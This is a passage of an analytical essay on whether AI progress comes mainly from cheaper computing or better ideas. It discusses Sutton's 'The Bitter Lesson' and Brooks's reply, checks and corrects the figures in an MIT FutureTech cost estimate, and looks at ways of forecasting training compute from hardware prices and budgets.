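Richard Sutton, who devised the learning rule in TD-Gammon, gave the best-known argument for the importance of computing in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first. But general methods that could exploit ever cheaper computing, above all search and learning, eventually overtook these programs. Sutton advised researchers to work on methods that keep improving as computing power grows.

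The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved to designing convolutional networks, which let a program recognise an object anywhere in an image, and to collecting and labelling the pictures. He also objected that relying on ever more computing was a poor plan when Moore's law was slowing and large training runs used so much energy.

The history of Go supports both of them on different points. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, and it became stronger than AlphaGo Lee, as Sutton would expect. But the game-specific features of KataGo and Ataraxos reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of play. These two programs don't test Sutton's claim that human knowledge eventually holds a program back, because both also learned from enormous numbers of games against themselves.

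*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* says it is largely a misinterpretation of Sutton's essay to conclude that only computing matters, and gives examples of programs that became thousands of times faster without new hardware. One translation program checked every possible pair of French and English words against every sentence. Counting only the pairs that occurred made it about 9 million times faster. Such examples show how inefficient ordinary code can be, but they are weaker evidence about neural networks, because specialists had already optimised matrix multiplication, the main operation in these networks. The author accepts that deep learning had seen no breakthrough of this kind in the preceding decade.

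The most explicit recent case for computing is MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, an essay from 2026 by Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson. They argue that researchers had many of the essential ideas long before they could use them. Shannon was predicting English text statistically in 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt was discussing deep networks by 1962. Better hardware would have shown earlier which ideas worked, and would have attracted more people and money to them. To show how far out of reach modern systems were, they estimate the cost of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in 2026 dollars:

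| Year | Machine | Cost of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer | $9 billion trillion |
| 2012 | Titan, a supercomputer | $12 billion |
| 2026 | Rented H100 GPUs | $105 million |

The essay describes the first fall as "719 trillion-fold", but $9 billion trillion divided by $12 billion is 750 billion. The calculation in its appendix gives about 720 billion, so the authors evidently wrote "trillion" for "billion". The mistake affects their later claim that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment between 1946 and 2012. The correct figure is only 1.7 times more.

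Their figures for investment also seem to be mislabelled. They use growth of 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and 4.3-fold a year since, which match Epoch AI's rates for total training compute. Those rates include the effect of cheaper hardware. If the figures are for total compute, training compute grew about 420 billion-fold from 1946 to 2012 while hardware improved 720 billion-fold, so spending on a typical run hardly changed. From 2012 to 2026, training compute grew 740 million-fold and hardware improved only 114-fold, which would mean spending grew 6.5 million-fold.

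The figure of 6.5 million is about right. AlexNet's training run cost about $56 at the price MIT FutureTech calculates for Titan. Multiplying that by 6.5 million gives about $370 million, a believable price for one of the largest runs today.

The corrected calculations support the essay's main argument about the period before 2012 and agree with the comparison of TD-Gammon and DQN, but they don't support the essay's contrast between decades of hardware progress and "minimal efficiency gains" since. The first period lasted 66 years and the second only 14. Computing became ten times cheaper every 5.6 years in the first and every 6.8 years in the second, a modest slowdown compared with the change in willingness to spend.

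The argument about ideas is less secure. Most of DQN's parts existed by 1992, but researchers then could not tell them apart from the ideas that would fail. Residual blocks, training on the program's own searches and the transformer all arrived after 2012, and some of the most expensive results depended on them. Brown and Fogelson would answer that researchers with better machines might have found these sooner, which is plausible but impossible to test.

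### Forecasts from the price of computing

A forecaster who uses only price-performance assumes, in effect, that budgets and algorithms stay the same. AlphaStar used 39 million times as much computing as DQN. With prices falling tenfold every five years, such a forecaster would have expected a run of that size to fit within DQN's budget in about 2051, but DeepMind completed one in 2019 by spending more.

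The opposite mistake is to project the total growth in training compute as if it all came from better hardware. At 4.4-fold a year, the compute used in training runs would grow nearly 3 million-fold in a decade. If price-performance improves 49 percent a year, cheaper computing accounts for only a factor of 54, and the rest has to come from higher spending. MIT FutureTech calculates that at the current pace, the computing for one leading model would cost more than the world's economic output by 2040. Growth in spending must slow before then unless AI makes the economy grow enormously.

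Brown and Fogelson describe three possible futures. In the first, AI that could transform the economy needs only a few factors of ten more computing, and companies reach it by spending more over the next few years. Price-performance is then almost no help in predicting when it arrives. In the second, it takes longer, but companies earn enough from better models to keep increasing their budgets, though more slowly than now. A forecaster would have to predict revenue as well as chip prices. In the third, larger models stop paying for themselves, budgets level off, and further progress depends on hardware getting cheaper.

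Only the third future fits a forecast based on price-performance. Training compute grows a thousandfold in under five years at the present rate of 4.4-fold a year. With flat budgets, the same growth takes 15 years if computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, and 30 years if that tenfold drop in price takes ten years, as it did for the best-value GPUs in the 2010s.

Better algorithms would shorten the wait, but probably by less than their recent progress suggests. The estimate that the computing developers need falls sixfold each year comes from a period when budgets for experiments were rising steeply. If computing helps researchers find better methods, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a slowdown in spending would slow algorithmic progress too. It would also do so because the largest gains Gundlach and colleagues found came from methods that save the most computing in larger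 runs.
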